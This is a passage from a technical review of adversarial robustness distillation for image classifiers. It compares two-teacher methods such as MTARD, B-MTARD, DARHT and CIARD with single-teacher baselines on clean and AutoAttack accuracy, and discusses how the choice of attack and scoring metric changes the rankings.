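The correct class always gets at least 1 − α of the target, so another class can overtake it only when α is above 0.5. If the attack fools a normally trained teacher into putting 95% on "dog" and 5% on "cat" for a photograph of a cat, the target at α = 0.6 is 57% dog and 43% cat, and the student learns the teacher's mistake. That would explain why, in the AKD results on CIFAR-10, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 with a normally trained teacher cut AA accuracy from 44.63% to 39.80% while clean accuracy stayed at about 86.2%.

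The ResNet-18 students in the next table all used α = 0.5 and had ResNet-18 teachers trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

| Teacher | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 84.22 | 46.99 | 56.91 | 19.67 |
| Normally trained | 86.28 | 44.63 | 61.90 | 21.23 |
| Four normally trained | 86.91 | 45.64 | 63.11 | 21.98 |
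| Adversarially trained, limit 2/255 | 86.25 | 46.13 | 61.64 | 22.33 |
| Adversarially trained, limit 8/255 | 83.13 | 47.33 | 57.74 | 23.59 |

On CIFAR-10, a student taught by the normally trained teacher gains 2.06 points of clean accuracy over a student with no teacher but loses 2.36 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gains 4.99 points of clean accuracy and 1.56 points of robust accuracy. Maroto and colleagues attribute the better results on CIFAR-100 to its many similar classes, which let soft labels convey more information.

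On CIFAR-100, the student of the ordinary robust teacher, trained at 8/255, also beats the no-teacher baseline on both clean and robust accuracy, as the normally trained teacher's student does. So some of the improvement there comes from soft labels of any kind. Compared with the robust teacher's student, the normally trained teacher's student gains 3.15 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.70 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it gains 4.16 and loses 2.36.

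A teacher with slight adversarial training, at a limit of 2/255, may be the best of these accurate teachers. On CIFAR-10, its student matched the clean accuracy of the normally trained teacher's student and had 1.5 points more AA accuracy. Such a teacher may not help MTARD in the same way, because a teacher's mistakes under attack reach the student in AKD but not in MTARD, where the clean teacher only classifies unmodified images.

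Maroto and colleagues also used two normally trained and two adversarially trained teachers, averaging their outputs to form the soft part of the target. As they shifted weight from the normally trained pair to the robust pair, the student's clean and robust accuracy changed smoothly. They recommend adjusting this weighting to choose a compromise between the two, so it works much like a loss weight.

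Their strongest result under AutoAttack (AA) used no accurate, non-robust model. A WideResNet-28, trained adversarially with extra generated images, weight averaging and data augmentation, reached 87.78% clean and 58.18% AA accuracy. A student with the same architecture and training recipe, taught by that network with α = 0.8, reached 88.40% and 61.23%. The student therefore beat its teacher on both measures, by about 3 points on AA, using only one robust teacher and some weight on the hard labels. So when a two-teacher method improves on plain adversarial training, that alone doesn't show that the clean teacher was responsible.

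### Extra examples that hold the boundary back

Adversarial training can push a decision boundary further from the training images than the attack limit requires. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that the margin, an image's distance from the boundary, grows needlessly along certain adversarial directions, and that this hurts clean accuracy. For example, if the attack limit is 8/255, a robust model must classify a photograph of a cat as "cat" under every change up to that size. A model that still does so at 20/255 may also classify some ordinary photographs of dogs as cats.

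Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds "helper" examples with deliberately wrong labels from a normally trained model. Training on a helper made from a cat image but labelled "dog" pulls the decision boundary back towards the cat. The helper has to lie beyond the attack limit, because a wrong label inside the limit would train the model to fail under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes HAT as TRADES with an additional regularisation term, so the loss still includes the usual robustness term.

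HAT uses the accurate model only to give the student a rough indication of where another class should begin, whereas MTARD trains the student to imitate the accurate model's confidence on clean images. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli claim that HAT notably improves accuracy "without compromising robustness", which amounts to Pareto dominance or close to it.

Later work broadly supports the diagnosis. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a larger attack limit in training gives more images an excessive margin. The images nearest the boundary are the most affected, and their attacked versions end up among natural images of another class. The paper's remedy is also meant to preserve more of a normal model's boundary. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) obtained helper examples with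 minimal extra computation while generating the usual attacks, and added them to several existing remedies for robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy when adversarial training goes on too long. Such remedies tend to lower clean accuracy, and Hameed and Buesser report that the helper examples raised it again without reducing robust accuracy.

### Several teachers at once

One of the earliest schemes with both kinds of teacher was also meant to reduce robust overfitting. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first train one network normally and another adversarially. They then train a new network adversarially, using soft labels from both to smooth its logits. They also smooth the new network's weights by averaging them over the course of training.

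*A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, AI-SCHOLAR's summary of the work, reports that clean and robust accuracy rose together. That result alone is little evidence of the normal teacher's effect, because the training command in the public code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting* (2021), loads two pretrained teachers and turns on weight averaging in the same run. The test is 20-step PGD. Isolating the normal teacher's effect would require a run with weight averaging and only the robust teacher, tested with AutoAttack.

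Deng, Palmer and colleagues allowed for any number of teachers. Their method in *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers*, DARHT, gives the student a separate set of outputs for each teacher, in addition to its own classification. With S_j for the outputs that imitate teacher T_j, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DARHT}} = \mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{KL}(S_j(x), T_j(x)), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-\mathrm{CE}(T_j(x),y)}}{\sum_i e^{-\mathrm{CE}(T_i(x),y)}}$$

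Each training image x is clean or attacked with equal probability. Because the outputs are separate, two teachers with conflicting probabilities don't have to share one target. They conflict only through the layers that all the outputs have in common.

The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a teacher gives the correct class, so e to the power of minus the cross-entropy is that probability. Each teacher's weight is therefore its probability divided by the sum of the teachers' probabilities. For example, if a clean teacher gives a photograph of a cat 99% for "cat" and a robust one gives it 80%, their weights are 55% and 45%. If an attack lowers these probabilities to 1% and 55%, the weights become 2% and 98%. MTARD assigns the clean teacher to clean images and the robust teacher to attacked ones in advance. DARHT would arrive at roughly the same assignment on attacked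 images by using the teachers' own errors.

The main comparison doesn't test that case, however, because both of its teachers were adversarially trained. One was the large WideResNet that taught MTARD's and RSLAD's students. The other was a vision transformer, whose architecture differs a good deal from a convolutional network's. Deng and colleagues tested the student, a ResNet-18, with Auto-PGD, which is one component of AutoAttack, so its AA accuracy could only be equal or lower.

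| Method | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 Auto-PGD | Tiny ImageNet clean | Tiny ImageNet Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 57.91 | 30.52 | 36.80 | 16.70 |
| MTARD | 64.27 | 24.06 | 40.90 | 13.70 |
| DARHT | 66.98 | 24.70 | 48.20 | 20.45 |

On CIFAR-100, DARHT beats MTARD on both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with RSLAD, its clean accuracy is 9.07 points higher and its robust accuracy 5.82 points lower, which gives it a higher W-Robust accuracy (45.8 against 44.2) but a lower harmonic mean (36.1 against 40.0). On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, DARHT beats both methods on both measures, though Deng and colleagues trained the competing models with DARHT's settings, which may not have suited those models. LAS-AT, an adversarial training method with a learnable attack strategy and no teacher, reached 44.86% clean and 21.96% robust accuracy, so DARHT is better than LAS-AT on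 one measure and worse on the other. The 25.75% improvement in the abstract is relative and corresponds to a gain of 7.03 points in W-Robust accuracy over MTARD.

DARHT's student also makes several passes over each image, with different random units switched off each time, and averages the results. If this randomness stays on during testing, it makes the attacker's gradients noisy. A gradient-based attack may then miss some adversarial examples, so the reported robust accuracy may be too high.

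The most useful experiment on adding a second teacher compared different pairs of teachers, all adversarially trained. With two WideResNets as teachers, a ResNet-18 student scored 63.6% clean and 20.1% under Auto-PGD on CIFAR-100. Two transformers gave 63.8% and 21.0%, and one of each did best on both measures, with 65.4% and 22.9%. Deng and colleagues think the teachers help because different architectures are vulnerable to different attacks. In a related test, 39.58% of the attacks that fooled the student also fooled the teachers in a mixed pair, compared with 46.48% and 49.81% for two matched pairs. A second teacher can therefore raise both clean and robust accuracy even when it is a robust model rather than an accurate, non-robust one.

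### Pushing the student away from the clean teacher

Lu and colleagues (2025), in *CIARD*, kept both of MTARD's losses and added two things. They penalise the student for resembling the clean teacher under attack, and they keep training the robust teacher. With T_nat and T_adv again for the clean and robust teachers, the student's loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CIARD}} = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x)) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T_{\mathrm{adv}}(x')) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x'))$$

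The last term, the "push loss", has a minus sign, so training increases this divergence. It covers only the attacked images that the clean teacher misclassifies, and it divides both models' logits by a temperature of 4. The attack also uses the clean teacher, searching for the x′ where the student's output differs most from the clean teacher's.

Pushing the student away from the clean teacher's wrong answer doesn't necessarily move it toward the right one. Suppose that the clean teacher gives an attacked image of a cat 90% for "dog", 9% for "cat" and 1% for "truck". At a temperature of 4, these become 53%, 30% and 17%. A student that gave "cat" 100% would have a divergence of 1.21 from this output, while one that gave "truck" 100% would have a divergence of 1.76. The push loss alone would therefore reward "truck". The robust teacher's term has to keep the student on "cat", so the weight λ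 presumably needs to be small enough to allow this.

The robust teacher stays fixed for the first 50 of 300 epochs, then trains on the current attacked images and their true labels at a very low learning rate. Lu and colleagues added this training step because they saw a fixed robust teacher's accuracy on the attacked images decline as the student developed. They also report that the clean teacher's robust accuracy improved during training. Its weights never changed, so it can't have become more robust, and the attacks on the later student probably transferred less well to it.

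The main results use 20-step PGD, again with RSLAD as the single-teacher baseline.

| Student and method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RSLAD | 83.99 | 53.94 | 58.25 | 31.19 |
| ResNet-18, B-MTARD | 88.20 | 51.68 | 65.08 | 28.50 |
| ResNet-18, CIARD | 88.87 | 51.70 | 65.73 | 28.05 |
| MobileNetV2, RSLAD | 83.20 | 53.25 | 59.01 | 30.19 |
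| MobileNetV2, B-MTARD | 89.09 | 47.56 | 66.13 | 28.47 |
| MobileNetV2, CIARD | 89.51 | 47.67 | 66.72 | 27.02 |

On CIFAR-10, CIARD has higher clean and robust accuracy than B-MTARD, but the differences in robust accuracy are only 2 and 11 test images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-100, one method has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy. CIARD has higher clean accuracy than RSLAD in all four comparisons, but its robust accuracy is 2.2 to 5.6 points lower. The average gain of 3.53% in defence against attacks reported in CIARD's abstract therefore can't mean that CIARD is more robust than the best single-teacher student under this attack.

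The ablation on ResNet-18 used a different version of PGD. Without either addition, the student reached 87.76% clean accuracy and 53.84% robust accuracy. Retraining the robust teacher raised these to 88.63% and 54.03%, and adding the push loss as well raised them to 88.86% and 54.54%. Most of the gain in clean accuracy therefore comes from retraining the robust teacher, not from using the clean one better. New two-teacher designs have continued to appear, including the information-bottleneck methods in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (July 2026).

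### Correcting the robust teacher instead

The true labels of the training images are already a perfectly accurate source. Park and Min (2024), in *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, use them to repair a single robust teacher, with no second model. Their method, DGAD, sorts each batch by whether the teacher classifies the clean image correctly. Where it does, the student learns from the attacked version. Where it doesn't, the student learns from the clean version only:

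$$L = \mathrm{KL}(S(x_{\mathrm{wrong}}), \hat T(x_{\mathrm{wrong}})) + \mathrm{KL}(S(x'_{\mathrm{right}}), \hat T(x'_{\mathrm{right}}))$$

The hat on T means that the teacher's output has been corrected. If the teacher's highest probability is on the wrong class, DGAD swaps it with the probability of the correct class. For example, if the teacher gives an image of a cat 48% for "dog", 40% for "cat" and 12% for "truck", the target becomes 48% for "cat", 40% for "dog" and 12% for "truck". DGAD makes the same swap for attacked images that the teacher gets wrong. Another term keeps the student's predictions consistent between the clean and attacked versions of every image, since otherwise each image would appear in only one form.

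Unlike B-MTARD's temperature adjustment, which changes a label's entropy, the swap changes which class comes first and leaves the entropy unchanged. A student that copied the corrected labels perfectly would classify every training image correctly, so the robust teacher's errors no longer limit a single-teacher student's accuracy on those images.

Park and Min sort the images because a fixed loss weight treats them all alike. Images that the teacher gets wrong then count as much towards robustness training as the rest, and attacks built from them can make the student worse. To test this, they ran AdaAD, a single-teacher method in which the teacher also classifies the attacked image, at several values of its loss weight α and plotted the results alongside DGAD's. They report better accuracy for DGAD on clean and attacked images. This is a fairer kind of test than the main tables for DARHT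 and CIARD, where each competing method has only one setting.

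## The case that a second teacher moves the frontier

### One teacher for each kind of image

Zhao and colleagues start from the premise that no single teacher is good at classifying both clean and attacked images. But the labels for the two kinds of image can come from different networks. If a clean teacher labels only the clean images and a robust teacher labels only the attacked ones, the student could in principle become more accurate on both kinds of image.

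The remaining conflict is then in optimisation. In ordinary multi-teacher distillation, all the teachers label the same images and push the student towards the same goal, high clean accuracy, but a clean teacher and a robust teacher push the student's weights in opposite directions. B-MTARD's temperature and loss-weight rules are meant to keep either teacher from dominating training.

This argument assumes that a network of the student's size can be both accurate on clean images and robust to attack. Better balancing might bring training closer to such a network if one exists, but otherwise it can only trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Zhao and colleagues aimed for a student as accurate as the clean teacher and as robust as the robust one. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 student ended 5.0 points below the clean teacher's clean accuracy and 5.6 points below the robust teacher's accuracy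 under AutoAttack. The shortfall could mean that no such network exists or that training didn't reach it. *CIARD* argues that the teachers' aims still conflict in B-MTARD, and points out that B-MTARD's MobileNet-v2 student has 0.17 points less clean accuracy than MTARD's. This is weak evidence of a conflict, since the difference is only 17 test images.

The premise about teachers has also weakened. The best robust network that Maroto and colleagues trained beats MTARD's robust teacher by about 3.5 points in clean accuracy and 8 points in AA accuracy. A better robust teacher might therefore recover some of the missing clean accuracy, although a small student may not inherit all of that teacher's improvement.

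Zhao and colleagues compared dividing the images between the teachers with an older method, in which the student is trained to match a weighted average of both teachers' logits on clean and attacked images alike. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD had higher W-Robust accuracy than the averaging method under all five attacks. Under AutoAttack, the strongest, it scored 67.82 against 67.09 for averaging. MTARD, which divides the images in the same way but doesn't balance the temperatures, scored 66.77, so dividing the images did not by itself beat averaging under that attack.

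A second experiment gave less support to the idea that each teacher passes on what it does well. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the clean ResNet-56 with a WideResNet-34-10 that had 95.83% clean accuracy, the student's W-Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 69.94 to 69.09. When they also replaced the robust teacher with a stronger one, it fell further, to 68.49. They call this a surprise but report only the weighted average, so it is unclear whether the student lost clean accuracy, robust accuracy or both.

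### Results against attackers who know the model

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a close variant called PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, and a MobileNet-v2 on all three datasets. Training lasted 300 epochs on CIFAR and 100 on Tiny ImageNet. They ran the competing methods mostly with the settings from the original papers, and for every method they kept the checkpoint with the best W-Robust accuracy.

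For CIFAR-100, the clean teacher had 76.65% clean accuracy, while the robust teacher, a very large WideResNet-70-16, had 60.96% clean accuracy and 30.03% AA accuracy. For Tiny ImageNet, both teachers were PreActResNet-34 networks. The clean teacher had 66.05% clean accuracy and the robust one 52.76%, so with the same architecture, robust training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points.

The next table shows results for the ResNet-18-type students in white-box tests, where the attacker knows the model's weights. SAT is plain adversarial training.

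| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA | Tiny ImageNet clean | Tiny ImageNet AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 84.20 | 43.49 | 56.16 | 19.76 | 50.08 | 18.54 |
| TRADES | 83.00 | 49.03 | 57.75 | 23.26 | 48.45 | 16.66 |
| ARD | 84.11 | 48.20 | 60.11 | 25.71 | 53.22 | 19.91 |
| RSLAD | 83.99 | 50.98 | 58.25 | 26.50 | 48.78 | 17.11 |
| MTARD | 87.36 | 46.18 | 64.30 | 21.31 | 52.98 | 16.84 |
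| B-MTARD | 88.20 | 47.44 | 65.08 | 23.98 | 56.81 | 17.71 |

B-MTARD has the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets and dominates MTARD on each. It also dominates SAT on CIFAR-10, by about four points on each measure, and on CIFAR-100, by 8.92 points in clean accuracy and 4.22 points in robust accuracy. It dominates TRADES on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, gaining 7 to 8 points in clean accuracy and about one point in robust accuracy.

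The case is weaker against the single-teacher methods. B-MTARD doesn't dominate ARD on any of the three datasets, or RSLAD on either CIFAR dataset. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 4.21 points higher than RSLAD's, but its robust accuracy is 3.54 points lower. It dominates RSLAD on Tiny ImageNet, but by only 0.60 points of AA accuracy, and RSLAD is more robust under both versions of PGD. Plain adversarial training (SAT) also dominates both RSLAD and TRADES on Tiny ImageNet, so beating those two is little evidence that the second teacher helps. Zhao and colleagues lowered SAT's learning rate on this dataset to improve its results, and RSLAD and TRADES might have benefited from similar tuning.

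The advantage over SAT depends on how well SAT was trained. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training of a ResNet-18 gave Zi and colleagues and Maroto and colleagues 2.3 and 3.5 points more AA accuracy, respectively, than it did here, though B-MTARD's 47.44% is still higher. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, however, the order is reversed:

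| July 2026 comparison | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.40 | 47.76 | 56.21 | 25.48 |
| TRADES | 83.51 | 49.75 | 57.37 | 24.94 |
| B-MTARD | 89.52 | 45.12 | 65.25 | 23.06 |

Here B-MTARD dominates neither method on either dataset. The paper doesn't report which baselines were retrained, so differences in training may explain part of the reversal. Still, B-MTARD's dominance over plain adversarial training isn't settled.

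The comparison with ARD may be better evidence for a moved frontier, even though B-MTARD doesn't beat ARD on both measures. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD's ResNet-18 has 4.09 points more clean accuracy than ARD's and only 0.76 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. Changing ARD's own loss weight, α, loses much more robustness for each clean point gained. When Goldblum and colleagues lowered α from 1.00 to 0.95 for a MobileNetV2, they gained 2.07 clean points and lost 4.14 robust points under PGD. With the same architecture, Zhao and colleagues' B-MTARD student has 5.66 more clean points than their ARD student, but 1.26 fewer robust points under a similar 20-step PGD attack and 2.02 fewer under AutoAttack. The robust teacher was probably the same network in both papers, since it scored 56.61% under PGD in each. B-MTARD therefore seems to reach a combination of clean and robust accuracy that changing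 α in ARD would not. These tables include only one setting of RSLAD, so they don't show whether RSLAD could reach it with more weight on its clean loss.

The full MobileNet-v2 results follow the same pattern with a few exceptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA | Tiny ImageNet clean | Tiny ImageNet AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.87 | 43.43 | 59.19 | 22.84 | 49.03 | 17.35 |
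| TRADES | 77.95 | 45.18 | 55.41 | 22.61 | 43.81 | 12.82 |
| ARD | 83.43 | 46.60 | 60.45 | 24.86 | 45.53 | 15.40 |
| RSLAD | 83.20 | 50.23 | 59.01 | 26.33 | 45.69 | 17.09 |
| MTARD | 89.26 | 41.02 | 67.01 | 21.61 | 50.50 | 15.06 |
| B-MTARD | 89.09 | 44.58 | 66.13 | 24.01 | 52.98 | 15.68 |

B-MTARD again dominates SAT on both CIFAR datasets and TRADES on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. This time it also dominates ARD on Tiny ImageNet, but SAT does too. On both CIFAR datasets, MTARD has slightly higher clean accuracy than B-MTARD, but its robust accuracy is 2.4 to 3.6 points lower.

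Zhao and colleagues base their main claim on W-Robust accuracy. With the ResNet-18-type students, B-MTARD beats the best competing method on the three datasets by 1.44, 2.20 and 1.41 points under one version of PGD, and by 0.33, 1.62 and 0.69 points under AutoAttack. *MMARD* (2025), which proposes a different robust distillation method, accepts that a clean teacher raises clean accuracy considerably but argues that the fall in robust accuracy defeats the purpose of robust distillation. This objection is decisive only if the goal is the most robust student, whatever its clean accuracy.

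### Results against attackers who see only the outputs

B-MTARD's advantages are largest in black-box tests, where the attacker doesn't know the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues argue in the original MTARD paper that these tests are closer to real attacks, since attackers seldom have the weights in practice.

They used two kinds of black-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial images against another network and tries them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits altered images to the target and uses its outputs to choose the next change. Square Attack alters square patches at random and keeps a change if it moves the model's scores toward a misclassification. RayS, which Zhao and colleagues added for B-MTARD, needs only the predicted class.

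Under Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the B-MTARD ResNet-18 kept 79.82% accuracy, compared with 78.58% for MTARD, 74.60% for ARD, 72.49% for TRADES, 72.48% for SAT and 72.47% for RSLAD. B-MTARD also led on CIFAR-100, with 49.40% compared with 47.20% for ARD, and on Tiny ImageNet, with 44.46% compared with 42.58%. On these figures alone, it would dominate every single-teacher method in the table.

But the attacker had only 100 queries per image, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack's version of Square Attack. An attack this weak leaves most correct answers unchanged, so a model with higher clean accuracy keeps most of its advantage. The next table compares RSLAD and B-MTARD under every attack that Zhao and colleagues used on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. FGSM is a single-step gradient attack, and CW uses a loss based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one.

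| Attack | RSLAD | B-MTARD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.99 | 88.20 | +4.21 |
| RayS, 100 queries | 75.60 | 80.98 | +5.38 |
| Square Attack, 100 queries | 72.47 | 79.82 | +7.35 |
| Transferred PGD | 63.96 | 65.29 | +1.33 |
| Transferred CW | 63.05 | 64.64 | +1.59 |
| FGSM | 60.41 | 61.42 | +1.01 |
| PGD, steps of 0.003 | 55.73 | 54.40 | −1.33 |
| PGD, steps of 2/255 | 53.94 | 51.68 | −2.26 |
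| CW | 52.67 | 49.88 | −2.79 |
| AutoAttack | 50.98 | 47.44 | −3.54 |

B-MTARD leads under all the weaker attacks but trails under all the stronger ones. Its higher clean accuracy accounts for 4.21 points of its 7.35-point lead under Square Attack, and for 5.89 of 6.54 points with MobileNet-v2. The black-box results therefore mostly reflect the gain in clean accuracy. They would matter more for a system that could limit an attacker to about 100 queries per image.

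The transfer attacks may understate the robustness of students that resemble the robust teacher. Zhao and colleagues built the attacks against that teacher, which also taught the ARD, RSLAD, MTARD and B-MTARD students. An attack built against one network tends to work better on networks that resemble it, and RSLAD trains its student to match the robust teacher on both clean and attacked images. SAT, which has no teacher, kept 64.84% accuracy under transferred PGD, compared with RSLAD's 63.96%, although its accuracy under AutoAttack is 7.5 points lower than RSLAD's.

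The B-MTARD paper is the better source for the black-box tables. In the 2022 paper, MTARD's Square Attack result for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 is 41.03%, which is the same as the entry for transferred CW and contradicts the 2.13-point improvement claimed in the text. The B-MTARD paper gives 48.13%.

### Checks for hidden gradients

Some defences look robust only because they make the model's gradients useless to an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists warning signs of this:

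- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

Zhao and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence that B-MTARD doesn't have this problem. It keeps much of its accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a full Square Attack. CW, an iterative attack, succeeds more often than one-step FGSM. White-box attacks succeed more often than black-box ones. Finally, the CIFAR-10 student has 60.34% accuracy against an attack that estimates gradients, but 54.40% against ordinary PGD, which computes them, so the true gradients help the attacker more than the estimates do.

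These checks cover the first two warning signs but not the last two. The black-box comparison is also fairly easy to pass, because an attack with 100 queries would probably do worse than PGD even if the gradients were partly hidden. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports fuller tests of its method. Accuracy under PGD fell from 43.65% at the usual limit to 10.70% at twice that limit and 0% at eight times, as it should if the gradients are useful. Random sampling of 100 points around each image that had survived PGD found no adversarial examples. Both tests take little compute, and B-MTARD would probably pass them, since it trains on PGD attacks and has no component designed to block gradients.

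Even passing every test would not prove that a robust accuracy figure is correct. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that passed such tests even though their robustness was overestimated. Their gradients were usable, but one part of the attack's loss dominated and sent the attack in a poor direction.

The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 do show a milder overestimate. Switching from PGD with steps of 0.003 to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 4.6 to 4.8 points for SAT, TRADES, ARD and RSLAD, but by 7.0 for B-MTARD and 7.4 for MTARD. The difference is smaller with MobileNet-v2, where B-MTARD loses 5.9 points and SAT loses 5.7. PGD can therefore make a two-teacher student look about two points better relative to its competitors than AutoAttack does. The 2022 MTARD paper has no AutoAttack results, so its comparisons probably overstate the benefit of a second teacher.

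## The case that it only picks another point

### What the extra clean accuracy costs

On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD's ResNet-18 student classifies 421 more of the 10,000 clean test images correctly than RSLAD's student does, but 354 fewer when the images are attacked with AutoAttack. These results also support the sceptical view that the second teacher traded robustness for clean accuracy, which a single-teacher method can do as well by putting more weight on clean images.

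Whether the trade raises a model's score depends on how much each kind of accuracy counts. Let clean accuracy have weight π and robust accuracy 1 − π. If a student gains Δc points of clean accuracy over RSLAD and loses Δr points of robust accuracy, its weighted average is higher when πΔc exceeds (1 − π)Δr. For B-MTARD this means

$$\pi > \frac{\Delta r}{\Delta c + \Delta r} = \frac{3.54}{4.21 + 3.54} \approx 0.46$$

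MTARD gains 3.37 points of clean accuracy over RSLAD and loses 4.80 points of robust accuracy, so its break-even weight on clean accuracy is 0.59. W-Robust accuracy sets this weight, π, at 0.5, which happens to fall between the break-even weights of B-MTARD and MTARD. B-MTARD therefore scores 0.33 points above RSLAD, while MTARD scores 0.7 points below it. Both two-teacher students would score below RSLAD at a weight of 0.4 and above it at 0.6.

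With MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-10, B-MTARD's break-even weight is 0.49 and its lead is only 0.12 points. The CIFAR-100 results are safer, with break-even weights of 0.27 for ResNet-18 and 0.25 for MobileNet-v2.

A lead of 0.33 points is smaller than most of the differences between two groups' results for the same methods. Zi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, and their W-Robust accuracies under AutoAttack differ by 0.4 points for ARD, 0.4 for TRADES and 0.8 for plain adversarial training, but by only 0.05 for RSLAD.

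The July 2026 comparison, *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, reverses the order of B-MTARD and RSLAD on CIFAR-10. RSLAD has 6.12 points less clean accuracy than B-MTARD but 6.37 points more AA accuracy, so it leads by about 0.1 points when the two accuracies are weighted equally. The methods tie when clean accuracy has a weight of 0.51. On CIFAR-100, B-MTARD still leads RSLAD, but by 0.9 points instead of 2.2. Of the two published B-MTARD results for CIFAR-10, the later one also trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy, with 1.32 points more clean accuracy and 2.32 points less robust accuracy.

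### How the attack changes the ranking

Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so under a weaker attack B-MTARD appears to lose less robust accuracy for the same gain in clean accuracy. The next table shows the break-even calculation for each white-box attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 students.

| Attack | B-MTARD's robust accuracy minus RSLAD's | W-Robust lead of B-MTARD | Break-even clean weight |
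|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +1.01 | 2.61 | none |
| PGD, steps of 0.003 | −1.33 | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| PGD, steps of 2/255 | −2.26 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| CW | −2.79 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| AutoAttack | −3.54 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Under FGSM, B-MTARD has higher clean and robust accuracy, so its weighted average of the two is higher whatever the weights. Under AutoAttack, its lead is seven eighths smaller. FGSM is such a weak attack that robust accuracy against it partly measures clean accuracy, which the average already counts.

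Switching to the harmonic mean doesn't solve this, because the ranking changes with the attack. In the July 2026 comparison of ten methods on CIFAR-10, B-MTARD has the highest harmonic mean under FGSM (72.07) and the lowest under AutoAttack (60.00), even though the trained models are the same.

MTARD's ranking against RSLAD is even less stable. In the CIFAR-100 results of *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers*, MTARD has the higher W-Robust accuracy under FGSM (47.90 against 46.49) and CW (43.86 against 43.23), while RSLAD is ahead under PGD (44.72 against 44.63) and Auto-PGD (44.22 against 44.17). RSLAD's leads are too small to count as wins, but they leave little of the advantage that the FGSM figures suggest for MTARD. The Auto-PGD figures come from new tests of the officially released models, and the rest come from the original papers.

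### How the score changes the ranking

Even with AutoAttack as the agreed test, the two usual scores disagree about B-MTARD. The harmonic mean H satisfies 2/H = 1/c + 1/r, where c is clean accuracy and r robust accuracy. Suppose a student moves from (c₀, r₀) to (c₁, r₁), gaining clean accuracy and losing robustness. Its harmonic mean rises only if

$$\frac{c_1 - c_0}{r_0 - r_1} > \frac{c_0\,c_1}{r_0\,r_1}$$

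The left side is the number of clean points gained for each robust point lost. W-Robust accuracy rises whenever this ratio is above 1. For the harmonic mean to rise, the ratio must be much higher, especially on hard datasets, where robust accuracy is low compared with clean accuracy. The next table compares B-MTARD's ResNet-18-type students with the single-teacher method that has the highest harmonic mean on each dataset.

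| Dataset | Compared with | Clean points gained | AA points lost | Gained per point lost | Needed to raise the harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | 4.21 | 3.54 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | 6.83 | 2.52 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ARD | 3.59 | 2.20 | 1.6 | 8.6 |

All three trades are favorable by W-Robust accuracy but clearly unfavorable by the harmonic mean. B-MTARD's harmonic means are 61.7, 35.0 and 27.0, compared with 63.4, 36.4 and 29.0 for the single-teacher students. On Tiny ImageNet, even plain adversarial training about matches B-MTARD, at 27.1.

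Sceptics have good reason to distrust W-Robust accuracy, the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, because it gives substantial credit even to a model with no robustness. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the normally trained ResNet-18 has 94.57% clean accuracy and scores 47.29, about 70% of B-MTARD's score. The July 2026 paper prefers the harmonic mean, which is 0 for such a network, because it "penalizes models that sacrifice robustness to artificially inflate clean accuracy".

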